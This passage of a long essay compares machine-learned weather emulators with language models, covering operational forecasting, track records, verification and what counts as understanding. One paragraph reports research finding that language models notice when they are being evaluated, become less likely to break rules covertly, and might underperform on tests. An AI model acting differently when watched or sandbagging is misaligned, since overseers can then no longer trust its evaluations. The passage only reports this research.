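Even so, emulators can't simply be copying the physics-based model behind ERA5, because a faithful copy would repeat its errors. Observations repeatedly pull ERA5 back toward the real weather, so each state is followed by one close to what really happened, which may differ from what the model would have predicted. A network trained on these sequences can learn to avoid some of the model's mistakes. The model's physics gave emulators complete and consistent maps to learn from, but it does not explain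 their lead.

WeatherNext 3 still depends on help from physics-based models where observations are sparse. Part of the network learns directly from weather stations, which are rare in the Andes and the Himalayas, and its forecasts there were strongly biased at first. Rasp and colleagues greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations at random locations each hour, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's physics-based model.

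### Physics in the design

Many emulators also have some knowledge of the Earth built in. *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* (Thuemmel, Karlbauer and colleagues, 2023) reviews these assumptions. GraphCast, for example, uses a spherical mesh and receives incoming sunlight and land height as extra inputs. Rasp and Thuerey's simpler network lacked such constraints, and in one case its three-day temperature forecast for London depended on conditions as far away as Hawaii, although disturbances usually take five or six days just to cross the Atlantic. A design that limits how far information can travel would make this mistake less likely. But a spherical mesh contains much less physics than the equations of motion, and differently designed emulators have similar skill, which suggests that no single design is essential.

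Hybrid models keep some of the equations themselves. In NeuralGCM, the rate of change of the state $x$ is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) + N(x),$$

where a conventional program computes $F$ from the equations of motion and a neural network supplies the rest, $N$. The developers trained the network inside the running program, so it learned corrections that work together with the equations.

Shipway and colleagues also describe a method that runs an emulator first and then nudges a physics-based model toward the result:

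$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) + \frac{\hat x - x}{\tau}.$$

Here $F$ is the whole physics-based model, $\hat x$ is the emulator's forecast, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the nudge, which acts only on large-scale temperature and wind. The nudge pulls the large weather systems toward the emulator's forecast, while the physics-based model adds local detail. This is surprising, because the equations of motion describe large systems best. The result supports the bitter lesson more than NeuralGCM does, because learning improves the forecast even where the physics is well understood.

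Boucher and colleagues place NeuralGCM among several models with about the same skill, so its built-in physics has given it no obvious advantage in ordinary forecasts. The physics may matter more under changed conditions. Gavin reports that AIMIP, a comparison of atmospheric emulators based on ERA5, found mostly unreliable responses to uniform ocean warming. But in separate experiments by Chen and colleagues, NeuralGCM's average temperature and rainfall responded realistically to such warming.

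Gavin thinks emulators fail this test partly because they have learned that the weather usually stays much as it was, so they hold the air temperature steady even when someone suddenly warms the sea. Training them on simulations in which ocean temperatures change abruptly and almost at random might help. The emulators would still be learning from data, but a physics-based model would have to generate it. Go programs could generate unlimited games by playing against themselves because programmers had given them the rules. Forecasters likewise need a model of how weather works to generate unlimited new weather, and so far the trusted models contain the physical equations.

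### Learning from observations alone

A cleaner test of the lesson is to leave the reanalysis out. ECMWF did this with GraphDOP, which learns only from the readings of satellites, weather stations, ships, buoys and balloons. (Microsoft has applied the same idea to regional forecasts in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026).) An encoder $E$ turns 12 hours of observations $y$ into lists of 1,024 numbers, one for each point of a global grid with a spacing of about 110 km. A processor $P$ moves these lists forward three hours at a time, and a decoder $D$ predicts what each instrument will read:

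$$\hat y_k = D\big(P^k(E(y)),\, m\big), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

Here $m$ describes the reading to predict, including its place and time and the satellite's viewing angle. Training compares the predictions with the actual readings over the next 12 hours. GraphDOP never receives the state of the atmosphere, so it has to infer that state, as the taxi and Othello networks did.

In *Learning from nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that learning from data had beaten built-in physics. GraphDOP's predicted infrared images, visible images and ground-based cloud reports showed the same clouds in the same places, even in the South Pacific, where stations rarely report clouds. The visible images are especially good evidence because places that were sunlit during the forecast had been dark 12 hours earlier, so GraphDOP must have inferred their clouds from other instruments.

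The researchers then trained a separate version whose only input was infrared satellite images taken from above the equator at 0° longitude. Its training targets still covered the whole globe. In a forecast for January 6, 2023, this version estimated the position and depth of a storm south of Iceland quite accurately, although infrared images do not measure surface pressure. It also reproduced the jet stream and the warm and cold air around the storm. On the side of the Earth outside the satellite's view, the forecast missed deep lows over the North Pacific, and its errors were about as large as those of a forecast of average climate.

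Training on squared error should produce this fallback wherever a network has no information. The contrast also confirms that the network got the storm from the images rather than from memorized typical January weather. But inferring pressure from clouds requires knowing what storms look like, not necessarily how they develop. Lean and colleagues don't know whether the network found the winds by following clouds from one image to the next or by recognizing patterns in a single image. The forecasts also kept some skill just east of the visible region, where winds carry weather from the area the satellite had seen. This is slightly better evidence that the network learned dynamics.

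Another experiment changed an input by hand. Some satellites scan from side to side, and near the edge of a scan they look through more air. Their readings there come from higher in the atmosphere and can differ by about 10°C from readings taken straight down. When the researchers told GraphDOP that every viewing angle was zero, this distortion disappeared from its predictions and the air masses became visible. No satellite looks straight down everywhere at once, so the network had never seen such a map. It may have needed only a simple rule, however. If a reading is roughly

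$$T + c(\theta),$$

where $T$ depends on the weather and $c$ on the viewing angle $\theta$, the network could have learned the average correction for each angle. Lean and colleagues leave open whether it learned anything more sophisticated.

They nevertheless find the phrase "world model" "particularly suitable" for GraphDOP. They argue that to predict so many kinds of observation, a network has to represent the underlying state of the atmosphere, how that state changes, and how each instrument measures it. Their experiments support this well for the state and the instruments. For how the state changes, they rely mainly on one storm, whose pressure fell by about 50 hPa in two days and which GraphDOP predicted well. They did not probe or edit the network's internal activity to confirm any of this.

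In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) add some evidence of dynamics by examining forecasts of a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022. When a forecast started earlier, the moisture readings that most affected it were farther west, as one would expect of a storm arriving from the west. But GraphDOP's design lets information travel only a limited distance in each layer, which Laloyaux and colleagues call a "built-in constraint". GraphDOP therefore has some built-in knowledge, even though it contains no equations of motion.

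### How good are these forecasts?

The original paper, *GraphDOP* (2024), presented forecasts up to five days ahead. In June 2025, ECMWF (2025) still saw "many deficiencies" in GraphDOP compared with both its physics-based model and AIFS. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-DOP* that GraphDOP had improved considerably by the following winter. Above the surface in the northern middle and high latitudes, it matched the physics-based model for the first 24 to 36 hours and then fell behind. Near the ground, its temperature error started at 1.8°C, compared with 2.4°C for the physics-based model, and stayed lower until the fourth day. Its near-ground wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days.

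These scores cover only June 2022, and GraphDOP's errors are larger in winter. The comparison also used the physics-based model at GraphDOP's coarser resolution. GraphDOP has another advantage near the surface because it trained on the same kinds of station readings that the researchers used to score it.

The best learned systems are well ahead of physics-based models. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beats ECMWF's physics-based model on the vast majority of variables and lead times. WeatherNext 3, which combines raw observations with analyses, has beaten the ensemble version of AIFS. In April 2026, Boucher and colleagues reported that GraphDOP was running daily as a prototype, but that its errors still grew faster than those of traditional models.

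*Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* (ECMWF, 2026) describes AIFS-DOP, a newer ECMWF network that reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 without using ERA5. The run took one working day. Against observations that neither AIFS-DOP nor ERA5 had used, its errors in upper-level wind were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. Its winds and pressures also largely fitted together as the Coriolis effect requires. AIFS-DOP had to learn that balance from observations, whereas an emulator trained on ERA5 could have learned it from the output of the physics-based model behind ERA5. The reconstruction is still too smooth at small scales and too humid in some very dry parts of the atmosphere.

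These results show that a network can learn a good deal of atmospheric physics without a reanalysis, but they don't yet show that this is the better way to forecast. That is consistent with Sutton's account, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and a more general method later overtakes it, but the later stage has not arrived. It may also depend more on data than on computation. *MarsNet* (2026) points out that there are too few observations of Mars to constrain a large network left free to learn from them. There are far more observations of Earth, but researchers can't extend the past record as they can add computing power.

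### Are language models an example?

Text and ERA5 both contain the results of earlier work. The states in ERA5 roughly obey the laws of physics, but the dataset doesn't include the laws themselves. A language model's training text, however, includes Newton's law of gravity, along with derivations and worked examples. A language model that correctly answers a question about an orbit may therefore be relying on Newton's discovery for much of its answer.

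Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of the bitter lesson. His 2019 essay ends by asking for AI systems that make their own discoveries instead of storing human ones. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and that the supply of text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another case of built-in knowledge losing. He also denied that language models have genuine world models, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

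Patel replied in an essay that the two kinds of learning work together, because training on text lets a model sometimes succeed at hard tasks, and it can then improve by trial and error. Patel's example was AlphaGo, a Go program that began by imitating human games and became better than any human. AlphaZero later surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games, so the human data was unnecessary, but it had not prevented AlphaGo from reaching superhuman play. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared training on text to evolution, because animals also begin life with much already built in. He agreed with Sutton that language models depend on human input throughout their development.

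These critics accept that language models inherit human knowledge and dispute only that it will hold them back. The Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026 support them, because models trained on human text produced results that the text did not contain. Sutton could answer that the agents succeeded through large-scale search and trial-and-error training, which his essay recommends. Neither side can separate the contribution of human text from that of search and trial and error without a comparable model that never learned from human text, and nobody has built one.

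## What does everyday use of the models settle?

Weather services put emulators into daily use while researchers were still arguing about whether the networks had learned any physics. Similarly, more than a billion people now use language models, although nobody has settled what the models understand. Success in daily use is good evidence that a model predicts well in ordinary conditions. How much more it shows depends on which results people check and how unusual the checked cases are.

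### Emulators enter service

ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day for 16 months before making it operational on February 25, 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. The center maintains an operational model and delivers its forecasts on schedule as part of its official output. ECMWF (2025) added an ensemble version, with 51 forecasts per run, on July 1. Version 2 of both models went live on May 12, 2026. On the same day, ECMWF (2026) upgraded the physics-based model that runs beside AIFS and announced the end of its real-time runs of other developers' emulators.

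The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed on December 17, 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). Its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) is a version of GraphCast that NOAA trained further on its own analyses. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model, the GFS, needs. NOAA also launched an ensemble of 31 emulator forecasts and a hybrid ensemble that adds 31 physics-based ones.

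Google DeepMind developed its cyclone model with the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for Atlantic and eastern Pacific hurricanes. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 as the first season in which the center used AI models in real-time operations. In August 2026, Google published a paper on the model in *Nature* and released its code. The model now produces 1,000 forecasts for each cyclone, up from 50 the year before, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

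### How a service decides

NOAA's evaluation shows what a weather service looks for in a model. *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 730 forecasts by the retrained GraphCast, started at different times in 2023, with those of the GFS. Ten days ahead, the emulator's error in the height of the 500 hPa surface was about 10% smaller than the GFS's, but in the first two days its errors in wind, humidity and rainfall were larger. In a later trial on live weather, it also had larger errors above the 100 hPa level, about 16 km up. It predicted cyclone tracks better than the GFS did, but was worse at predicting the cyclones' winds.

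For temperature near the ground, the result depended on which dataset counted as the true weather. Measured against NOAA's own analyses, the emulator did worse than the GFS for the first four or five days. Measured against ERA5, on which GraphCast was originally trained, it had smaller errors than the GFS after the first day. A weather service therefore has to choose a reference dataset before it can say which model is better.

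The live trial began in April 2024, nearly 20 months before the launch. NOAA supplements such scores with case reviews. The Environmental Modeling Center's *Model Evaluation Group (MEG)* describes the weekly presentations that staff have given since 2012 on high-impact weather and systematic model errors. ECMWF's evaluation team keeps a public list of known faults in AIFS and looks for what ECMWF calls "strange behaviours", such as spurious snowfall in the ensemble version.

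A service may adopt a model despite known faults. NOAA launched AIGFS knowing that it forecast cyclones that were too weak, and addressed this in version 1.1 on July 27, 2026. *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (National Weather Service, 2026) says the developers replaced the squared error at each grid point with an error calculated from patterns of different sizes, an approach similar to one Subich and colleagues had used to reduce blur in GraphCast. The notice says the change improves forecasts of cyclone intensity and rainfall, but gives no figures. Routine public scoring of AIGFS began only in June 2026, six months after the launch. *Development of Operational Verification Capability for the NOAA Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast* (Shi, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) calls standardized scoring "critical to building operational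 trust".

Both services kept their physics-based models. One reason is that the emulators take their starting states from them. Another is that two models with different errors are more useful together. Suppose that two forecasts have errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, and that the correlation between the errors is $\rho$. The average of the two forecasts has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

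If $\rho$ is 0.6, averaging reduces the error by 11%. Wang and colleagues report that the hybrid ensemble consistently outperforms both of its halves on all major atmospheric quantities, although its cyclone intensity forecasts are worse than those of the physics-based half. A service can benefit from combining the two kinds of model without knowing why they make different mistakes.

### DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

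The NHC scores every forecast against a final record of the storm, which its staff reconstruct afterward. Since some storms are easier to predict than others, it also computes a baseline error $e_b$ from a simple statistical model, which uses only the storm's recent behavior and the typical behavior of past storms. If the forecast's error is $e$, its skill is

$$100 \times \frac{e_b - e}{e_b}.$$

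The official Atlantic track forecasts for 2025 had a skill of 72% at two days, which means their errors were 28% as large as those of a baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and the average past storm. DeepMind's model did slightly better, so it must have used much more information than the baseline, though it could still have blended regional patterns from past weather.

| 2025 season | Storm track | Maximum wind |
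|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | Slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead | Similar to the official forecast, but worse at 12 hours and four days |
| Eastern Pacific | Better than the official forecast from two to five days ahead | Best single model up to two days; physics-based hurricane models were better after that |

The forecasters could see DeepMind's output when they wrote the official forecast, so the two are not independent. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific storms, which came before the model was available. Two of the NHC report's four authors also co-wrote Google's paper on the model, but scoring a position or a wind speed leaves little room for favoritism.

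The model has continued to do well. By early September 2026, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases was more accurate than either.

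For people who have to order evacuations, a forecast's consistency matters as well as its average error. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii that month, DeepMind's model had the most accurate track overall, but its predictions jumped back and forth. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. NHC forecasters deliberately change their forecasts gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy in return for consistency.

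The model's best-known success is Hurricane Melissa, which reached Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa's historic landfall* (2026) reports that five days earlier, when Melissa was still weak, the model gave an 80% probability that it would hit Jamaica at that strength. By then, forecasters had spent months checking the model. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett also singles out Melissa but warns against judging a model by one storm. A model that gave a probability of 40% would also have looked prescient, and one such landfall is only twice as likely if the true probability is 80% as if it is 40%. Melissa was the strongest hurricane on record to hit Jamaica, but the training data included nearly 5,000 cyclones,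 at least one of them as strong.

ECMWF's experience suggests where some of DeepMind's skill at predicting wind comes from. In 2025 AIFS forecast hurricane tracks very well, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity. Its winds were on average almost 29 knots (54 km/h) too weak. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, left AIFS unchanged and trained a second, much simpler system to predict AIFS's errors from its forecasts. On the 2025 storms, which they had kept out of the training data, the correction reduced the average bias to about 2 knots. During rapid intensification, it cut the typical error from around 70 knots to 23. The corrected winds were about as accurate as those of DeepMind's model.

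The correction used only what AIFS had already forecast, so those forecasts must have contained much of the information needed to predict a storm's strength when combined with the usual relationship between forecast patterns and observed winds. DeepMind trained its model on observed cyclones as well as gridded weather, so the model could have learned that relationship directly. This may help explain why it predicts intensity well on a 28 km grid, which is too coarse to show a hurricane's core. Google DeepMind describes the reason for this accuracy as "an open research question".

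### Is a track record enough?

Some people who rely on these forecasts doubt that the models have learned any physics. Michigan Public (2025) says AI models know nothing about physics, and quotes Franklin as saying they find subtle patterns in historical records. Yet in Franklin's own figures for the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model ranked first. On the pragmatic view, these points are compatible, because a forecast needs a track record, and whether the network understands the weather is a separate question.

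The developers of AIFS can also work without a settled answer. They write that emulators trained on squared error "still display physically robust characteristics", citing Hakim and Masanam, but also that such models are prone to breaking physical laws. An early version of AIFS predicted negative rainfall. In some places it also predicted more convective rain, the kind that falls in showers and thunderstorms, than total rain, which is impossible because one is part of the other. The developers fixed this by having the network predict a fraction $c$ between 0 and 1, and calculating

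$$P_{\text{convective}} = c\,P_{\text{total}}.$$

The fix guarantees that the two quantities agree, so their agreement is no longer evidence that the network has learned how they are related. The fix still improved the rain forecasts, together with similar limits on other quantities.

A model can also forecast well while its dynamics are unrealistic. Until May 2026, the operational AIFS did not correctly form the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and its vertical motion was too strong high in the atmosphere. Version 2 corrected this, but Clare and colleagues report that the added realism did not translate directly into better scores. Training had given vertical motion little weight, so the fault need not have affected the winds and temperatures that most users care about. The scores therefore couldn't have shown whether AIFS had learned this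 part of the atmosphere's behavior.

The main limit of a track record is that it covers only conditions like those already met. If a certain kind of storm has a 5% chance of occurring in any year, the probability that a three-year record contains none is

$$(1-0.05)^3 \approx 0.86.$$

Even when the record includes rare cases, an average can hide them. Suppose an emulator's errors are 10% smaller than a physics-based model's on 99 days in 100, but three times as large on the remaining day. Its average error is still about 8% smaller, even though it fails on the day when people may most need a warning.

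This is why researchers who found that emulators underestimated record heat, cold and wind have urged caution. One of them, Erich Fischer of ETH Zurich, told Tandon that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne, who was not involved in the study, said the result justified continuing to run physics-based models despite their cost. Newer emulators have since done better on record heat, but both researchers' arguments require only that nobody can be sure in advance how emulators will handle an unprecedented event.

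The conditions also include the software that supplies an emulator's input. After AIFS became operational, it began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF staff called "Rain Pox". In slides, ECMWF (2026) traced the fault partly to changed soil moisture values in an upgraded physics-based model. When ECMWF prepared the next major upgrade, tests showed that it would increase the old AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%, so the developers retrained AIFS on data from the new system. The atmosphere had not changed in either case. These faults are weak evidence against learned dynamics, because a physics-based model can also go wrong when it starts from another system's soil moisture. But they show that a model's track record applies to a particular version with a particular source of data.

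People need a reason other than a model's record to trust its forecasts of conditions outside that record. The equations in a physics-based model provide one, because scientists have confirmed them in laboratories and in many other fluids. But they don't guarantee a good forecast. In 2025, ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no skill at predicting the intensity of Atlantic hurricanes, partly because its grid is too coarse for their cores. An emulator's responses to altered conditions could provide a similar reason for trust if they were accurate enough. People can therefore decide whether to use tomorrow's ordinary forecast without knowing what a network has learned, but the question matters when they decide whether to believe a forecast of something unprecedented.

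Weather services have another practical reason to want an answer. Hogsett says forecasters need to understand why an AI model produced its result, and that research on this is still under way. Gavin thinks emulators learn only correlations, but accepts that they do well in the domain they were designed for. He says confidence in an emulator depends on being able to check it against the original physics-based model, and that emulators don't help us understand why things change.

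### Which uses of language models have a checker?

AIGFS runs four times a day and forecasts 16 days ahead in six-hour steps, so NOAA can score 1,460 forecasts a year at 64 lead times each. Each forecast can be compared with weather that hadn't happened when the model was trained, so the answers can't have been in the training data. No comparable test covers the full range of uses of a language model. Benchmarks come closest, but they often reuse fixed questions whose answers can leak into the training text. Companies can also collect users' ratings every day, but people who ask a question because they don't know the answer will have trouble judging the reply.

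Computer code is one of the better cases, since a programmer can run it and compare the output with what it should be. These checks are also a track record, with the same limit. Consider a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100, so a programmer could test it on almost two centuries of dates and find no fault. Someone who knew the calendar rules and read the program would see the mistake at once. Understanding a short program can reveal errors that tests miss, but nobody can yet read a language model or a weather emulator in this way.

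A proof checker is stronger than any set of tests because it verifies every step of an argument that may cover infinitely many cases. Mathematicians who accept a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations don't have to trust the model that wrote it or decide what the model understood. They do have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they care about, which a checker can't do for them. A checker can confirm both OpenAI's proof, which allowed an outside force on the fluid, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's, which did not.

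Many other uses allow only a partial check. A reader can compare a summary with the original document, but doing so every time would defeat the purpose of asking for a summary. If one summary in ten contained a serious error, a reader who spot-checked 30 would still have a 4% chance of finding none, since $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. People who follow advice about a career or an illness see what happens afterwards, but not what would have happened if they had done something else. For an interpretation of a poem or a judgment about fairness, there may be no agreed answer to compare with.

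Hurricane forecasts also pass through experts before they reach the public. NHC forecasters compare DeepMind's output with that of other models, discount sudden jumps and write the official forecast themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets the model's answer directly and has to judge whether to rely on it.

The pragmatic position offers little guidance for uses without a checker, because there is no track record to consult. A model's success with proofs and programs does not establish that its advice is reliable, since advice is a different kind of task and the checker contributed to that success. When a checker rejects bad proofs before anyone sees them, the remaining proofs do not show how often the model is wrong.

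## Where does the comparison between weather and language break down?

Forecasters can check a weather emulator partly because they agree on what its output describes and can compare it with the one real atmosphere. An emulator also does only one task, and anyone can download ERA5, the dataset it is usually trained on. Language models do thousands of different tasks, their developers mostly keep the training text secret, and there is no agreed state for text to describe. The same kind of evidence can therefore support different conclusions about an emulator and a language model.

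### One atmosphere, many worlds

A text can describe the real world, an invented one, or the real world as somebody mistakenly believes it to be. People form mental models of fictional worlds too, as Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, so a system that predicts text well would need more than one. Let $x$ be the text so far, $w$ the next token, and $s$ a possible situation, including who is writing and why. An ideal predictor would compute

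$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, p(w \mid s, x).$$

A text predictor can produce a false statement even when it has the facts. Suppose that 80% of texts beginning "The Earth is flat because" come from believers and 20% from writers making fun of them. A predictor with perfect knowledge of astronomy should then continue that opening with a sincere but false argument 80% of the time. A wrong answer to a direct question is better evidence that the predictor lacks the facts, because the question makes clear that the person wants the truth. By contrast, a weather emulator's forecast of a weak wind is simply wrong if the wind turns out to be strong.

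Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as calling text "a projection of the world". Satellite images are also projections, so GraphDOP, which learns from them, resembles language models more than GraphCast does. But physics fixes the relation between the atmosphere and a satellite reading, so GraphDOP can learn the effect of the viewing angle and apply it everywhere. Text has no such fixed relation to the world, because writers leave out what they think readers already know, and some of them joke or lie. A faulty thermometer also gives false readings, but they aren't intended to persuade anyone.

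Weather fields are also continuous, unlike text. The average of two pressure maps is a third, blurrier map, but two words have no average. A language model expresses uncertainty by spreading probability over many tokens, so the argument about whether blur counts against learned physics has no direct counterpart for text. Weather emulators, in turn, could not meet a standard as strict as Balogh and Jelasity's soundness, because every forecast is at least slightly wrong, whereas a chess move is either legal or illegal.

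### Tests that only one of them can take

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a test for emulators that has no equivalent in text. In an observing system simulation experiment (OSSE), researchers treat one simulated atmosphere as the truth and feed simulated observations of it to a model that started from a different state. This study inserted only temperatures and measured whether the other variables also moved closer to the truth. The heights of pressure surfaces should do so, because the thickness of the air between pressures $p_1$ and $p_2$ depends on its average temperature $\bar T$:

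$$\Delta z = \frac{R\,\bar T}{g}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

Here $R$ is the gas constant for air and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. This gives the rise of about 20 m per degree at the 500 hPa level.

| After inserting temperatures | Error in the height of the 500 hPa surface, at four latitudes | Error in the east–west wind at 500 hPa, near the equator |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66–82% smaller | about 52% smaller |
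| Prithvi WxC | 41–68% smaller | about 31% smaller |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19–40% smaller | about 6% smaller |
| GraphCast | 53–162% larger at three of the four | 8.5% larger |

Three of the four networks therefore responded to temperature in roughly the right way, although nothing in their training required it. GraphCast's poor result fits the faults that Tian and colleagues found in its gradients. But its errors were already growing rapidly by day 40 without any inserted data, so instability may explain part of its failure in the later tests. A physics-based model that computes heights from temperatures would pass the height test automatically.

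A language model has no temperature field to overwrite, but it can give the formula, work out the 20 m, and explain that the relation assumes a balance between gravity and pressure. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose measuring understanding with "what" questions, which ask for facts, "why" questions, which ask for explanations, and what-if questions, which ask how things would have gone under different conditions. They hold that anyone who can answer the what-if questions should also be able to answer the "why" questions. Emulators don't fit this ordering well. Pangu-Weather gave a plausible answer when Hakim and Masanam in effect asked what would happen to a hurricane in dry air, but it can't explain the result. A language model can provide an explanation, though it may have taken it from a textbook.

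Barman and colleagues argue that researchers should judge machines by what they can do, because teachers judge students that way and rarely examine the mechanisms in their heads. Millière and Buckner caution that a test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people pass it. In one study, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a child can tell that someone else holds a false belief. Small changes that left the reasoning the same made language models do much worse. Several tests of emulators have a similar problem, because meteorologists devised them for physics-based models, where a failure usually points to a programming error in equations that the model is known to contain. Passing the same test is weaker evidence in an emulator's case, because nobody programmed the equations into it.

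A language model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models' written reasoning often mentioned that a situation looked like an evaluation, and that this awareness made the models less likely to break rules covertly. The finding is about conduct. Recognizing a physics test can't teach a model physics, but it could lead the model to perform below its ability or behave more carefully than in ordinary use. GraphCast's input contains weather, the time and some geography, and nothing that identifies an experiment. An artificial starting state can make an emulator respond oddly, but only because the numbers are unfamiliar.

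### How much of the physics is known?

The right answer for weather is only partly known, though the comparison so far has treated it as available. The equations of motion are well established, but physics-based models approximate clouds and turbulence, so the law $F$ in the state-map condition is an estimate in practice. ERA5 is also an estimate, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) points out that training optimizes emulators to reproduce a dataset, regardless of what physicists already know. Where ERA5 is wrong, training pushes the network to repeat the error.

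If an emulator disagrees with a physics-based model, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which. Scoring both against an analysis may not help either. Let $\sigma_m$ be the typical error of a forecast compared with the real weather, $\sigma_a$ the typical error of the analysis, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two errors. The measured error $D$ is then given by

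$$D^2 = \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_a.$$

Suppose that the analysis is wrong by 0.5°C, the physics-based forecast by 1.0°C and the emulator by 0.9°C. If the physics-based model helped to produce the analysis, its error might have a correlation of 0.6 with the analysis error, while the emulator's error is uncorrelated with it. Measured against the analysis, the physics-based model's error is then 0.81°C and the emulator's is 1.03°C, so the emulator scores worse even though its forecast is more accurate. An analysis that shares the emulator's errors would favor the emulator instead. This may be why the assessment of NOAA's emulator depended on the reference dataset.

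Instruments whose readings went into neither model avoid this problem, even if they are inaccurate. If thermometers are wrong by 1.5°C, independently of both forecasts, the measured errors are 1.80°C and 1.75°C. The more accurate forecast still has the smaller measured error, although it takes many readings to detect such a small gap. ECMWF used such observations to compare AIFS-DOP with ERA5.

A smaller error is not enough to show that the emulator has learned a better law, because blurring a forecast can also reduce its error. Researchers would also need to check that the forecast keeps realistic detail and that its advantage survives when conditions change. An emulator that creates air out of nothing is wrong, but one that produces less rain from a cloud than a physics-based model does could be closer to nature, because the physics of clouds is uncertain. A physics-based simulation with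 a grid fine enough to represent that cloud could help decide. Agreement among emulators is weaker support, since most of them learned from ERA5 and would share its mistakes.

Craig and colleagues propose that emulators solve unconventional equations, which isn't a criticism of emulators. If someone wrote those equations down, they would have to pass the same checks against independent observations as any other approximation.

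### Does the emulator understand the weather?

People who agree completely about the physics could still disagree about what counts as understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements in a table and gets 83% of a set of questions right. The other uses the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. If understanding is judged by performance, the first program could understand falling objects better, at least until someone asks about a time that isn't in its table, but if it is judged by what is inside the system, the second program understands them better.

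The same choice arises between GraphCast, which had smaller errors, and HRES, which contains the equations. Few people would say that HRES understands the weather, so containing the right equations is not enough for understanding as most people use the word. Most people wouldn't accept accurate forecasts as enough either.

Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that someone might add: the right causal history and subjective experience. Emulators meet the first more directly, because they are linked to the weather through instruments and a reanalysis, while language models are linked to it mostly through what people wrote about it. On the second, the philosopher Cheryl Chen says in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that someone who remarks that it's raining has presumably felt rain, and that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT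 is not. On that view, better forecasts or probes could not settle the matter for either emulators or language models.

A well-known philosophical account of understanding is about scientists rather than machines. De Regt and Dieks (2003) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that scientists need theories that are intelligible to them, and that what makes a theory intelligible varies with the context. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) say that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. One test of intelligibility is whether scientists can recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A meteorologist passes this test if she sees a low-pressure system on a map of the Northern Hemisphere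 and knows at once that the wind will circle it counterclockwise.

An emulator can't take this test. GraphCast runs through the same 16 layers for every forecast and has no quicker, rougher way to reach the general outcome. It is much faster than HRES, but it still produces a full numerical forecast. A language model can give the meteorologist's answer in a sentence. However, de Regt and colleagues describe passing the test as sufficient for intelligibility, not necessary, and they wrote it for scientists using a theory. An emulator's inability to take it therefore doesn't show that the emulator lacks understanding of some other kind.

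In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cite a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. They describe human understanding as working with little data and compact causal models, and see the progress from epicycles to Kepler to Newton as typical of it. Neural networks instead use correlations on an enormous scale. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that if this produces superhuman predictions, it could count as a new mode of understanding.

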